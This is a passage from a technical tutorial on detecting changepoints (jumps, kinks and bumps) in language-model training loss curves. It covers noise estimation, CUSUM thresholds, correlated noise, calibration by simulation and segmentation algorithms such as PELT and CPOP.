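| | Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| | Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Porian and colleagues, web text | Seed, while the loss is above 7 | About 0.05 |
| | Seed, once the loss is below 3 | About 0.002 |
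| *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* | Initial weights only | 0.011 |
| | Data order only | 0.016 |
| | Neither, with matched effective learning rates | About 0.002 |

The last source gives average gaps between pairs of curves, and the others give standard deviations, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. In the runs of Porian and colleagues, the variation between seeds was about 25 times larger early in training than late, so a single noise level is not adequate for the whole curve. Ajroldi and colleagues saw up to three times as much variation with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. The last row suggests that comparing two runs with the same initial weights and data order is much more sensitive than comparing two independent runs.

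A fixed validation set removes most of the sampling noise from comparisons between checkpoints, because the same documents are hard for both. If the losses on individual sequences had a correlation of 0.99 between two checkpoints, the sampling error of 0.00063 nats in each checkpoint's loss would leave an error of about 0.00009 nats in the difference. The noise from the wandering of the weights would remain, and it was already the larger part of the noise in the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues.

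Teams with only one run can roughly estimate this remaining variation from the scatter between its late checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that, across benchmarks, this scatter closely tracked the variation between seeds, although the study used test scores, not losses.

### Estimating the noise from one curve

The simplest estimate of the noise level comes from the differences between neighbouring values. Differencing removes almost all of a slow trend, and a jump affects only one difference. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the differences have a standard deviation of √2 × σ. To keep spikes from inflating the estimate, analysts usually take the median absolute deviation of the differences, which is their median distance from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and dividing by √2 then gives σ. *K2-V2* (2025),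 the technical report on an open language model, uses the median absolute deviation to flag loss spikes, with a trailing window of about 1% of the run.

As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz warn, the estimate from differences is too low when neighbouring errors are positively correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the differences have a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ², and the estimate of σ shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Meanwhile, averages become less accurate, because correlated errors do not cancel as well. The relevant quantity for an average over many readings is the *long-run variance*,

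σ²(1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between readings one step apart, ρ₂ between readings two steps apart, and so on. In the simplest model of correlated noise, called AR(1), each error is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a fresh random part. The long-run variance is then σ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The table shows the effect on an average of 400 readings when σ is really 0.012 nats.

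| Correlation ρ | σ estimated from differences | Error of the average, from that estimate | True error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0120 | 0.00060 | 0.00060 |
| 0.5 | 0.0085 | 0.00042 | 0.0010 |
| 0.8 | 0.0054 | 0.00027 | 0.0018 |

At ρ = 0.8, the analyst thinks the average is almost seven times as accurate as it really is, which leads to many false alarms, as the next section explains.

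One way to estimate the long-run variance is to take a stretch of residuals with no apparent changepoint, cut it into non-overlapping bins of m steps, and multiply the variance of the bin means by m. As m grows, this product rises and then levels off at the long-run variance. If it keeps rising, the residuals still contain a trend or a slow drift.

### Why bins are safer than a moving average

Smoothing a loss curve with a moving average makes it easier to read but harder to test for changepoints, because it correlates the errors in nearby values. With a window of 100 steps, neighbouring values share 99 of their 100 readings, so their errors have a correlation of 0.99 even if the original noise was independent. If the standard deviation of the smoothed curve's noise is then estimated from differences between neighbouring values, the estimate is ten times too small.

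Smoothing also distorts the shapes the analyst is looking for. A centred window of 100 steps turns a jump into a ramp 100 steps long and rounds off a kink over the same distance. A trailing window, which uses only past values, also delays everything by about 50 steps. Many dashboards show an exponential moving average, which has the same problems, so the test should start from the raw log.

Even the raw log may contain averages. Porian and colleagues recorded the mean loss over every 20 steps and had to shift each value back by 10 steps. This correction mattered a lot early in training, when the loss was falling fast.

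Non-overlapping bins avoid most of these problems. The analyst averages steps 1 to 100 into one value, steps 101 to 200 into the next, and so on. Independent noise remains independent, and its standard deviation falls by a factor of ten. Correlated noise becomes less correlated if the bins are much longer than the span over which it is correlated. However, a change can be located only to within about one bin. In the worked example from the previous section, 100-step bins would keep the bump, but 1,000-step bins would lose it.

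On a logarithmic axis, it makes sense to let the bins grow with the step number, but later bins then average more readings and have less noise. Fearnhead and Grose (2022) describe *cpop*, software for finding kinks that accepts unevenly spaced points and weights each one according to its noise. They also advise against differencing the data to turn changes of slope into changes of level. If the single-step noise is 0.012 nats, the differences have a noise of 0.017 nats, while the kink from 0.02 to 0.05 nats per 100 steps shifts their mean by only 0.0003 nats.

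### Telling drift from a jump

Even after careful detrending, the residuals may wander slowly because the trend formula was slightly wrong or the weights drifted. A method that expects a constant level between changepoints will chop such a curve into many false segments. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, designed a method called DeCAFS for this situation. It describes each reading y_t as a level μ_t plus an error ε_t:

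- y_t = μ_t + ε_t
- μ_t = μ_{t−1} + (small random step) + (jump, usually zero)
- ε_t = φ·ε_{t−1} + (fresh random part)

The small steps accumulate, so the level follows a *random walk* and doesn't tend to return to earlier values. The errors follow an AR(1) process and fade, where φ corresponds to ρ above. DeCAFS searches for the levels and jumps that best fit the data, with a fixed penalty β for every jump. It reports a jump where the fitted level moves by more than √β times the typical random step. A common choice is β = 2 ln n, where n is the number of readings. With 4,500 bins, this gives a threshold of about 4.1 typical steps.

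To estimate the drift and the correlated noise separately, Romano and colleagues compare readings k apart, for k from 1 to 15. Away from jumps, the variance of the difference is

k·σ_drift² + 2σ²(1 − φ^k),

where σ_drift is the standard deviation of a random step and σ that of the error. The first part keeps growing with k, and the second levels off. Take σ = 0.003 nats and φ = 0.5. Without drift, readings 15 bins apart typically differ by 0.0042 nats. With a drift of 0.001 nats per bin, they differ by 0.0057.

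The separation is least reliable when the drift is strong. Romano and colleagues caution that a fast random walk looks much like a constant level with highly correlated noise. Without drift, a simpler approach may be enough. In their simulations, a standard method with a higher penalty per changepoint worked surprisingly well unless φ was above about 0.5.

DeCAFS is also a poor choice for finding kinks and bumps. It detects only jumps, and after a kink the residuals move away from zero in small steps, which the model can fit as part of its random walk. It suits questions such as whether the loss shifted abruptly when the data changed.

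### Marking scheduled changes

Planned events cause some changepoints, and it is best to list these events before looking at any test result. Afterwards, it is too easy to find a planned event near an unwanted changepoint, or to overlook a planned event near an exciting changepoint.

| Event | Likely effect on the curve | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up | Changes the shape of the early decline | Compare with a run that had the same warm-up |
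| Learning-rate decay | The loss falls faster | Include the learning rate in the trend |
| New data mixture | A jump, and perhaps a new noise level | Analyse each phase separately |
| New batch size | A kink against steps, and a new noise level | Plot against tokens and re-estimate the noise |
| Restart or new hardware | None, if all is well | Mark the step and check the residuals on both sides |

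The list should also include other settings, such as weight decay, since reducing it bent the curves of the small Anthropic models. Many events, such as the 1,000-step rise in the learning rate after the *K2-Horizon* team switched data, should be listed as intervals rather than single steps.

Subtracting a standard amount for learning-rate decay will not work. When Ajroldi and colleagues lowered the rate over the last 20% of each run, the resulting drop in loss varied with model size and run length, and was generally larger for higher learning rates and smaller batches.

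Warm-up can move an apparent break as well as create one. The break in one model's curve came later than expected, and Mircea and colleagues suspect the cause was a longer warm-up, of 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. Qiu and colleagues left out the first billion tokens when fitting their trend. Omitting them is reasonable for estimating E, but a changepoint search should still cover this period because induction heads can form during it.

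## Testing for one change: false alarms and misses

An analyst can test whether the level or slope of the residuals changed at some point. Noise alone will always make some split of the curve look like a change, so the test needs a threshold that noise rarely exceeds. The test's miss rate depends on the size of the change, the noise and the number of steps in the window.

### Comparing the levels before and after

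Take n residuals with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and suppose the level may have jumped after step τ. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under two descriptions, each fitted as well as possible. One has a single level throughout, and the other has separate levels before and after τ. For Gaussian noise, twice the logarithm of that ratio comes down to a difference in squared errors:

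LR_τ = (S₀ − S_τ)/σ².

Here S₀ is the sum of squared deviations from the overall mean, and S_τ is the sum of squared deviations from the two separate means. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, show that the numerator equals C_τ², where

C_τ = √(τ(n − τ)/n) × |mean before τ − mean after τ|.

This is the CUSUM ("cumulative sum") statistic, so named because running totals of the data are enough to compute it for every τ. The square root adjusts for the lengths of the two segments. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(n/(τ(n − τ))), so C_τ/σ is that difference measured in standard errors.

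For example, suppose n = 1,000, σ = 0.05 nats, and the first 300 residuals average 0.012 nats more than the other 700. The square root is 14.5, so C is 0.174 nats, C/σ is 3.48 and LR is 12.1.

If the analyst had picked step 300 in advance, perhaps because the data mixture changed there, this would be strong evidence of a change. Without a change, LR at a fixed location follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. LR then exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 12.1 in only about one case in 2,000.

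### Why a search needs a higher threshold

The analyst usually doesn't know τ, so they take the largest LR over all possible splits. A maximum of 12.1 over 999 splits is much less surprising than an LR of 12.1 at a single split chosen in advance.

The simplest correction adds up the false-alarm probabilities of all the splits, which gives an upper limit on the chance of any false alarm. With a threshold of 2 ln n, that limit shrinks slowly towards zero as n grows. For n = 2,800, the threshold is 15.9 and the limit is 19%. The actual chance of a false alarm is only about 0.5%, because neighbouring splits share almost all their data and so rarely produce separate false alarms.

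In theory, the largest C/σ in a very long series follows a Gumbel distribution, which implies a threshold for LR that grows only like 2 ln ln n. But real series approach this limit slowly, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found the resulting thresholds highly conservative. They recommend simulating many series of pure noise, recording the largest LR in each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. The table compares the options for n = 2,800. Its second row uses a standard approximation for the maximum of correlated Gaussian values, which should be close to the simulated value.

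| Threshold for LR | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One location, chosen in advance | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Search over all locations | About 11 | About 19 |
| Search, using the Gumbel limit | 13.9 | 32 |
| Search, using 2 ln n | 15.9 | 15.9 |

At n = 1,000, the 5% threshold for a search is also about 11. The LR of 12.1 in the example therefore exceeds that threshold but not 2 ln n, which is 13.8.

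### Why false alarms cluster at the ends

The changepoint reported in a false alarm is often near the start or end of the window. Splitting the data after step 1 or after step 2 gives quite different comparisons, because the second reading makes up half of the new first segment. The signed statistic's values at these two splits have a correlation of only 0.71. In the middle of a window of 2,800 steps, moving the split by one step leaves a correlation of 0.9993, and the split has to move about 470 steps before the correlation falls to 0.71. A few splits near either end therefore give noise many more separate chances to cross the threshold than the same number of neighboring splits in the middle.

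Setting a minimum segment length rules out the splits most prone to false alarms, which allows a lower threshold. The effect is larger when the test also covers changes in variance, because two or three readings can easily lie close together by chance. In simulations of such a test with n = 1,000, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that about 60% of false alarms came from segments of just two readings, the shortest allowed. Requiring at least ten readings lowered the 5% threshold from 17.3 to 13.5. *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences* (Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a threshold that varies with the position of the split, so that a false alarm is about equally likely at every position.

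Both remedies make it harder to find a real change near either end of the window. This matters for induction heads, which form very early in training. It helps to choose a window that extends well past the suspected period on both sides, if the log covers that range.

### How strong a change must be

The chance of a miss depends on the *signal strength* ν, which is the value LR would have at the true changepoint if there were no noise. For a jump of Δ nats in the middle of the window, every reading is Δ/2 from the overall mean, and two separate means would fit perfectly. The squared errors therefore fall by n × Δ²/4, and

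ν = nΔ²/(4σ²).

If a fraction q of the window comes before the jump, the 1/4 becomes q(1 − q). A jump one-tenth of the way through has 36% of the signal strength of the same jump in the middle.

A test for a kink compares one straight line with two lines that meet at the changepoint. Suppose the slope changes by δ nats per step in the middle of the window, and let x be the number of steps from the middle.

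1. The kink adds nothing before the middle and δx after it. This equals δx/2 + δ|x|/2 on both sides.
2. The first part is a straight line, so the single-line fit absorbs it completely. What remains is δ|x|/2, a V shape.
3. By symmetry, the best straight line through the V is flat, at its average height.
4. The values of |x| are spread evenly from 0 to n/2, so their variance is (n/2)²/12 = n²/48.
5. The remaining squared error is n × (δ²/4) × (n²/48) = δ²n³/192.

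Dividing by the noise variance gives

ν = δ²n³/(192σ²).

A formula in *Off-line detection of multiple change points with the Filtered Derivative* (2010) provides a check on ν. The paper's method fits a separate line to each side of a suspected kink and compares their slopes. With n/2 steps on each side, the difference between the fitted slopes has a variance of about 192σ²/n³, which leads to the same ν.

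At the true changepoint, the signed square root of LR is roughly normal with mean √ν and standard deviation 1. A normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time, so for a 90% chance of detection

√ν ≈ √threshold + 1.28.

This is slightly cautious, since LR may be even larger at a neighbouring split.

With an illustrative noise level of σ = 0.05 nats and a threshold of 2 ln n, detecting a jump of 0.01 nats takes about 2,800 steps. At n = 2,800, ν = 28, so √ν = 5.29, and the requirement is √15.9 + 1.28 = 5.27. Detecting a slope change of 0.00001 nats per step takes about 5,200 steps, since √ν is then 5.41 and the requirement is √17.1 + 1.28 = 5.42. By the end of those steps, the loss is 0.026 nats away from its old path.

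With noise of 0.012 nats, as in the *K2-Horizon* run, and still assuming independence, the same jump would take only about 110 steps to detect and the same kink about 1,950. Ignoring the slow growth of the threshold, a jump half as large takes four times as many steps to detect, while a slope change half as large takes only about 1.6 times as many.

The kink calculation is optimistic because it treats the loss as a straight line apart from the kink. Real loss curves bend, and a trend flexible enough to follow the bend also absorbs much of the V. Fitting a parabola to the same window removes exactly 15/16 of the V's squared error, so the signal strength falls to a sixteenth and the kink in the example takes about 13,500 steps to detect. Estimating the curvature from a longer stretch of the run preserves some of the signal strength.

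The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold for the 0.01-nat jump. The two middle columns assume a window of 2,800 steps.

| Threshold for LR | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Steps for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 20% | 1% | 1,700 |
| 12 | About 3% | 3% | 2,300 |
| 15.9 (2 ln n) | About 0.5% | 10% | 2,800 |
| 20 | About 0.08% | 21% | 3,300 |
| 25 | Below 0.01% | 38% | 3,900 |

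Raising the threshold from 8 to 25 more than doubles the steps needed to detect the jump, but adds only about a third to the steps needed to detect the kink. A low threshold makes sense for picking stretches of training to study more closely, because a false alarm then only wastes some analysis. Someone who wants to publish the date of a transition has more reason to choose a high threshold.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that a longer window makes a jump easier to detect but hardly improves the estimate of when it happened, because most of the information about its timing is in the readings close to it. Kinks are harder to date than jumps because the likelihood ratio changes little as the split moves away from the true location.

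A single-kink test can also put the changepoint where the slope doesn't change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give an example with kinks at steps 400 and 600, in which the test would choose step 500 even without noise. A bump in a loss curve contains several changes of slope, so this is a risk when looking for induction heads. When the changes are jumps, a single-change test still tends to put the changepoint near one of them.

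### What correlated noise does to the error rates

All these figures assume independent noise. With AR(1) noise and a coefficient of 0.5, the long-run variance is three times as large, so without any change, LR at a given split in the middle of the window averages 3 instead of 1. A threshold of 15.9 is then equivalent to a threshold of 5.3 on independent noise, and the false-alarm rate rises from about 0.5% to about 40%. If the analyst also estimates σ from neighbouring differences, the estimated variance is half the true one, which raises the average LR to 6 and makes a false alarm more likely than not.

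Multiplying the threshold for LR by 3 brings false alarms back under control but causes more misses. Detecting the same changes 90% of the time then takes about 9,300 steps instead of 2,800 for the jump, and about 7,600 instead of 5,200 for the kink.

Another approach is to build the correlation into the likelihood. In a simulation with 80 readings, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that this hardly improved on the ordinary CUSUM with a properly raised threshold until the coefficient reached about 0.7. Above that, ignoring the correlation in the statistic greatly reduced power. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on telecommunications data, with thresholds set for the same false-alarm rate. In the first of three datasets, the ordinary method reported 889 changes and the method with the correlation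 built in reported 4,030. Nobody knows how many were real, but the method with the correlation built in was faster to detect the changes that both methods found.

The more elaborate method needs a good estimate of the correlation. Fan and colleagues found that it did worse than the ordinary method when the correlation was strong and they estimated it from only a short record. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) points out that undetected changes in the record make the noise look more correlated than it is, which raises the threshold too far and causes misses.

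When the noise is very strongly correlated, raising the threshold may make the test miss almost every change. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024) found that their detector constantly raised alarms on strongly correlated noise unless they made an adjustment, which then caused it to miss most changes. They recommend removing the correlation first, for example by testing the residuals of an autoregressive model.

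### What spikes and heavy tails do

Loss curves also have more extreme readings than Gaussian noise would produce. Averaging over long segments dilutes these readings, so they again cause false alarms mostly near the ends of the window, where one segment is short. If the one-step *K2-Horizon* spike of 15 typical fluctuations were the last reading in a window, it would by itself give an LR of about 225. In the middle of a 2,800-step window, it would shift the average of one half by about a hundredth of a typical fluctuation and give an LR below 0.1.

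Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz saw the same pattern with milder outliers. They simulated noise from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The extra false alarms appeared mainly near the two ends of the series, and requiring at least 25 readings in each segment reduced them.

Another option is to compare ranks instead of averages, so that a spike counts only as the highest reading, however high it is. *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) compared a rank-based test with CUSUM on series of 200 readings. CUSUM was somewhat more powerful with Gaussian noise but less powerful with very heavy tails. For a loss curve with a few obvious spikes, it seems simpler to remove them and keep CUSUM, as long as the rule for removing them is fixed in advance.

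### Why detected changes look too large

The natural estimate of a jump's size is the difference between the averages before and after the detected changepoint. This estimate is too large on average, because the analyst reports a size only when the difference passes the threshold, and because the search picks the split partly where noise made the difference look large.

Suppose the window in the earlier example had only 1,400 steps. The 0.01-nat jump then has a little under an even chance of detection. With a threshold of 2 ln n = 14.5, the smallest difference that can pass in the middle of the window is

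2σ√(14.5/1,400) ≈ 0.0102 nats.

The difference has to be even larger anywhere else in the window, so every jump the test reports will look bigger than the true 0.01 nats.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz measured the bias in 10,000 simulations of each of three cases, all with a jump in the middle.

| Readings | True jump | Signal strength ν | Chance of detection | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
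| 100 | 0.5σ | 6.25 | About 50% | 62% |
| 400 | 0.5σ | 25 | Over 97% | 7.4% |
| 100 | σ | 25 | Over 97% | 5.7% |

The last two cases have the same signal strength and nearly the same bias, although one jump is twice the size of the other. A large estimate can therefore still be biased if the LR barely passed the threshold. It is better to locate the change using the training loss, then measure its size by comparing validation losses at checkpoints on either side, or losses at the same steps in a run with another seed. Neither set of losses was used to select the changepoint, so this largely avoids the selection bias.

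### Calibrating on curves without a change

Rules such as 2 ln n rely on assumptions that a real loss curve rarely meets. Simulation can use a noise model fitted to the run itself. Fan and colleagues describe a procedure for series with a constant level, and it extends to a loss curve if each simulated curve includes a trend:

1. Fit a smooth trend and a noise model, using a stretch with no apparent change to estimate the noise.
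2. Simulate a curve of the same length from that trend and noise.
3. Estimate the trend and the noise again from the simulated curve, exactly as for the real one.
4. Run the full search and record the largest LR.
5. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and use the value that 5% of the simulated curves exceed as the threshold.

Step 3 is easy to leave out, but it matters because a fitted trend follows some of the noise and an estimated σ is sometimes too low. A threshold based on the true values would therefore be wrong for an analyst who has only estimates. The analyst should also treat the simulated curves the same way as the real one. For example, an analyst who tries three window lengths on the real curve and keeps the best result should do the same on each simulated curve.

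The threshold's accuracy still depends on the noise model. Simulated AR(1) noise lacks the spikes, slow drift and unusual documents that real runs without a change would contain, but real runs take much more compute. Kakati had four such control runs for each version of the image encoders and set each threshold 10% above the largest value seen in them. Without the 10% margin, a new run that behaves just like the controls would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold. The controls also used a different distribution of shapes, and Kakati doesn't claim a particular false-alarm rate for the method.

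With these thresholds, the three changepoint methods applied to the training loss caught at most 4 of the 26 declines in time. The best signals caught 9. One of these, an estimate of how many dimensions the encoder's outputs effectively occupy, also raised alarms in 6 or 7 of the 13 runs without a decline.

### Testing whether changes coincide

An analyst with several series from the same run may want to know whether they change together, for instance whether the loss falls fastest just when the prefix-matching score rises. A *circular shift* can test this without a noise model. The analyst moves one series along by a random number of positions and wraps values that fall off the end around to the beginning. This preserves the series' own ups and downs but makes its timing relative to the other series arbitrary. If the real alignment is closer than nearly all the shifted ones, it is unlikely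 to be due to chance.

Circular shifts cannot provide a test for a changepoint in a single loss curve, because shifting a curve that has a jump only moves the jump, and may add another where the original end meets the original beginning.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used circular shifts in *Learning to Read Out* to date a change in a language model's unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They described the matrix at 32 checkpoints in terms of shared directions, then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far those directions rotated. They scored each stretch of training by the geometric mean of the six normalised measures, which is high only where several measures are high together. They then shifted the six series independently 200 times and recalculated this score each time.

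The best stretch was the same in three Pythia models, from step 512 to about step 1,600. The p-value, the estimated chance of a score that high under random shifts, was 0.005 for the 160-million- and 1-billion-parameter models and 0.04 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With 200 shifts, 0.005 is the smallest possible value because the real alignment counts as one of the 201 cases. For OLMo-2-7B, the best stretch was from step 9,000 to 28,000, with a p-value of 0.12, so chance alignment remains a plausible explanation.

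The Pythia result is less certain than a p-value of 0.005 suggests. He et al. appear to calculate a p-value for each stretch and report the best stretch, which raises the same problem as searching over τ. They could correct for the search by recording, for each set of shifts, the best score anywhere in training.

A more basic difficulty is that most things in a network change fastest early in training. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) notes that a circular-shift test is valid only if, when there is no real link, shifting doesn't change the series' statistical behaviour. A series that changes quickly early and slowly later fails this condition. Two unrelated measures will both be high at the start, but most shifts move the peak of one into a period when the other is low.

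In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) found very high false alarm rates when they used circular shifts on drifting series. They trained agents in separate runs, so that none could influence another, and tested pairs for influence at the 5% level. All the series drifted because each agent explored less as training went on. The test with circular shifts falsely detected an influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 98.2% in another. Their statistic measured information flow between agents, so these rates do not carry over to the Pythia result, but drift could affect that result too.

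Shuffling values only within short blocks of training, where the drift is small, gave much better results, with false-alarm rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. The drawback for loss curves is that shuffling within blocks preserves any change slow enough to span several blocks. If the loss and the prefix-matching score both move gradually over several blocks, the shuffled series will rise and fall together almost as closely as the real ones, and the test will miss the link.

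## Fitting segments to a finished run

The tests so far check a curve for a single change. With a complete log, an analyst can also estimate how many changes there are, and when and how large each one is. Analysts usually do this by fitting flat levels or connected straight lines, either to the residuals or to the loss on axes where a run with no changes would be nearly straight.

### One kink at an unknown step

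The simplest model with a kink is *segmented regression*:

y = a + bt + δ(t − τ)₊

Here y is the loss at step t, and (t − τ)₊ equals t − τ after step τ and zero before it. Statisticians call τ the *knot*. The slope is b up to the knot and b + δ afterwards. For any fixed τ, ordinary least squares gives a, b and δ, so the analyst tries every plausible τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error.

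The kink example in the first section had seven noise-free readings (3.00, 2.98, 2.96, 2.94, 2.89, 2.84 and 2.79 nats) with the knot at the fourth. The table gives the smallest squared error for each choice of knot, divided by σ², where the noise level σ is 0.012 nats.

| Knot at reading | None | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error / σ² | 11.6 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

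An approximate 95% interval contains every knot whose value is within 3.84 of the smallest value. Here the interval runs from reading 3 to reading 5, so the analyst knows the knot's position to within about one reading either way.

For a knot in the middle of a window of n steps, a short calculation gives the standard error:

1. A line fitted to half the window has a standard error of 2σ/√(n/2) at the end nearest the knot.
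2. The gap between the two lines at that point has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4σ/√n.
3. The lines cross where the gap is zero, and the gap changes by δ per step. Dividing by δ turns an error in the gap into an error in the knot.

The standard error of τ is therefore about 4σ/(|δ|√n), or n/√(12ν) in terms of the signal strength ν from the previous section. A knot picked at random from the window would have a standard deviation of n/√12, so fitting the data reduces the error by a factor of √ν.

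For the slope change of 0.00001 nats per step that took 5,200 steps to detect with σ = 0.05, the knot's location has a standard error of about 280 steps and a 95% interval of about ±540 steps. AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.5 would widen the interval to about ±940 steps.

These intervals assume that the curve consists of two straight lines. A gradual bend can be hard to tell from a kink, since a parabola and a kinked line can each fit most of the other. When the data follow a parabola, two lines that meet in the middle of the window remove 15/16 of the squared error left by a single line. A gradual bend will therefore look like a kink unless the remaining sixteenth stands out from the noise, and the interval around the knot may still be narrow. Fitting a smooth bend to the same window and comparing the errors is a worthwhile check.

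### Several changes at once

Two knots, like those that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the prefix-matching score, are few enough to find by trying every pair. More knots make this impractical. They also always reduce the squared error, so the analyst has to charge for each one. The standard criterion is a *penalised cost*,

(squared error)/σ² + βK,

where K is the number of changes and β is the penalty for each.

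For jumps, *optimal partitioning* finds the exact minimum. Let F(t) be the lowest cost for the first t readings, and let C(s, t) be the scaled squared error of readings s + 1 to t around their own mean. If the last jump comes right after reading s, the readings up to s form a smaller problem that the algorithm has already solved. So

F(t) = the minimum over s < t of F(s) + C(s, t) + β,

starting from F(0) = −β. The algorithm computes F(1), F(2) and so on, notes the best s each time, and finally traces the jumps back from the end. For 4,500 bins this takes about 10 million comparisons, although there are 2^4,499 possible segmentations.

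PELT ("pruned exact linear time"), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, gets the same answer faster by discarding values of s that can no longer be the best place for the last jump. It discards s when F(s) + C(s, t) is greater than F(t), because at every later time a last jump at t will then give a lower total than a last jump at s. When jumps keep occurring throughout a series, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series.

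Kinks need a different algorithm because the lines have to meet. The best line after a knot depends on the height at which the previous line ended, so the two sides are no longer separate problems. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty*, solve this with a method called CPOP, which keeps track of the height as well. Let f_t(φ) be the lowest cost for the first t readings if the fitted line has height φ at reading t. Then

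f_t(φ) = the minimum over s and φ′ of f_s(φ′) + C(s, t, φ′, φ) + β,

where C is now the scaled squared error of a straight line from height φ′ at s to height φ at t. Each possible set of knots gives a parabola in φ. The computer stores only the parabolas that are lowest for some φ, and these are usually few enough to handle. In the tests of Maidstone and colleagues, a series of 10,000 readings with about 100 kinks took a few minutes. Exhaustive search had been feasible for perhaps 200 readings.

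A raw loss log is much longer than that, so an analyst will want to bin the readings or use a coarser grid of possible knots. On 6,400 simulated readings, Fearnhead and Grose first allowed knots only at every 16th reading, which gave 38 candidates, and then searched every position close to a candidate. This was 10 to 100 times faster than the full search. It found the same number of kinks and placed each within two readings of where the full search put it.

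*Binary segmentation* is a popular shortcut. The analyst runs a single-change test on the whole series, splits the series at the change it finds, and repeats the test on each part. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, say it often works well for large, well-separated jumps, but early mistakes are permanent because the method never revisits a split.

For kinks, the first split is often such a mistake. In the previous section's example with kinks at steps 400 and 600, binary segmentation would split at step 500. It could then find one real kink in each half, but the false kink at step 500 would remain. The same can happen with a bump.

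One fix is the narrowest-over-threshold method. It runs the single-change test on many random windows and accepts the change from the shortest window that passes the threshold, because a short window is unlikely to contain two changes. Maidstone and colleagues found that this method located kinks well but estimated the underlying curve less accurately than CPOP. They had less success with trend filtering, which penalises the total size of the slope changes instead of their number. Splitting one kink into several smaller ones in the same direction leaves that total unchanged, so trend filtering tends to report too many kinks.

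### Choosing the penalty

The usual default is again 2 ln n, which is 16.8 for 4,500 bins. As with the threshold for a single change, the value should be higher when the noise is correlated. For AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.5, it should be about 50.

The right penalty is rarely clear, so Fearnhead and Grose recommend scanning a range. The CROPS algorithm finds every segmentation that is optimal for some penalty in the range, and there are usually few. In one simulation with 200 readings and three kinks, penalties from 7.5 to 50 produced only six segmentations. Multiplying the penalty β by c² has the same effect as assuming that the noise is c times larger, so this scan also covered noise levels from 0.8 to 2.2, a range that includes the true level of 1.5.

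To choose among the segmentations, an analyst can plot the remaining squared error against the number of changes. Real changes reduce the error a lot and spurious ones only a little, so the plot should have an elbow at the right number. It did in a simulation by Fearnhead and Grose with 500 readings, ten kinks and correlated noise. But a gradual bend can also produce an elbow. For a parabola, which has no kinks, a fit with one kink leaves 1/16 of the squared error of a straight line and a fit with two leaves 1/81, so the plot has a convincing elbow at one kink.

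Two other settings matter for loss curves. The first is the noise level, which is much higher early in training. When Fearnhead and Grose assumed constant noise in a simulation where the noise grew, they got two false kinks in the noisier part. Their remedy is to fit once, estimate from the residuals how the noise varies, and fit again with each reading weighted accordingly. The second is a minimum segment length, which stops the method from fitting clusters of kinks to outliers. On simulated data with heavy-tailed noise and three real kinks, they found 11 kinks without a minimum. A minimum of 10 readings removed the extra clusters, but a minimum of 40 made the method miss a real kink because the first two real kinks were only 25 readings apart.

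Correlated noise is especially misleading for slopes, because a slow random drift looks like a change of trend. Grantham and colleagues give the example of global temperature, which seems to rise faster after about 2015, at 0.021°C a year instead of 0.015°C. The yearly values have an autocorrelation of about 0.53. After accounting for that, the surge is not statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

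### The point of greatest change in slope

A much simpler rule needs no model of the noise. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used it to date breakthroughs in BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words. For a measure f and a chosen span Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

With Δ = 5,000, the value at step 50,000 depends only on the checkpoints at 45,000, 50,000 and 55,000. The formula finds the sharpest upward bend. This is where a rise begins in a test score, but where a drop levels off in a loss, so an analyst looking for the start of a drop in loss has to reverse the sign.

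The choice of Δ can change which step the rule picks. In Section 2's table of invented losses, a bump starts at step 800. With the sign reversed and Δ = 100, the rule picks step 800. With Δ = 1,000, only step 1,000 has readings at the right distances on both sides, and there the rule detects only the strong slowdown after the start of training.

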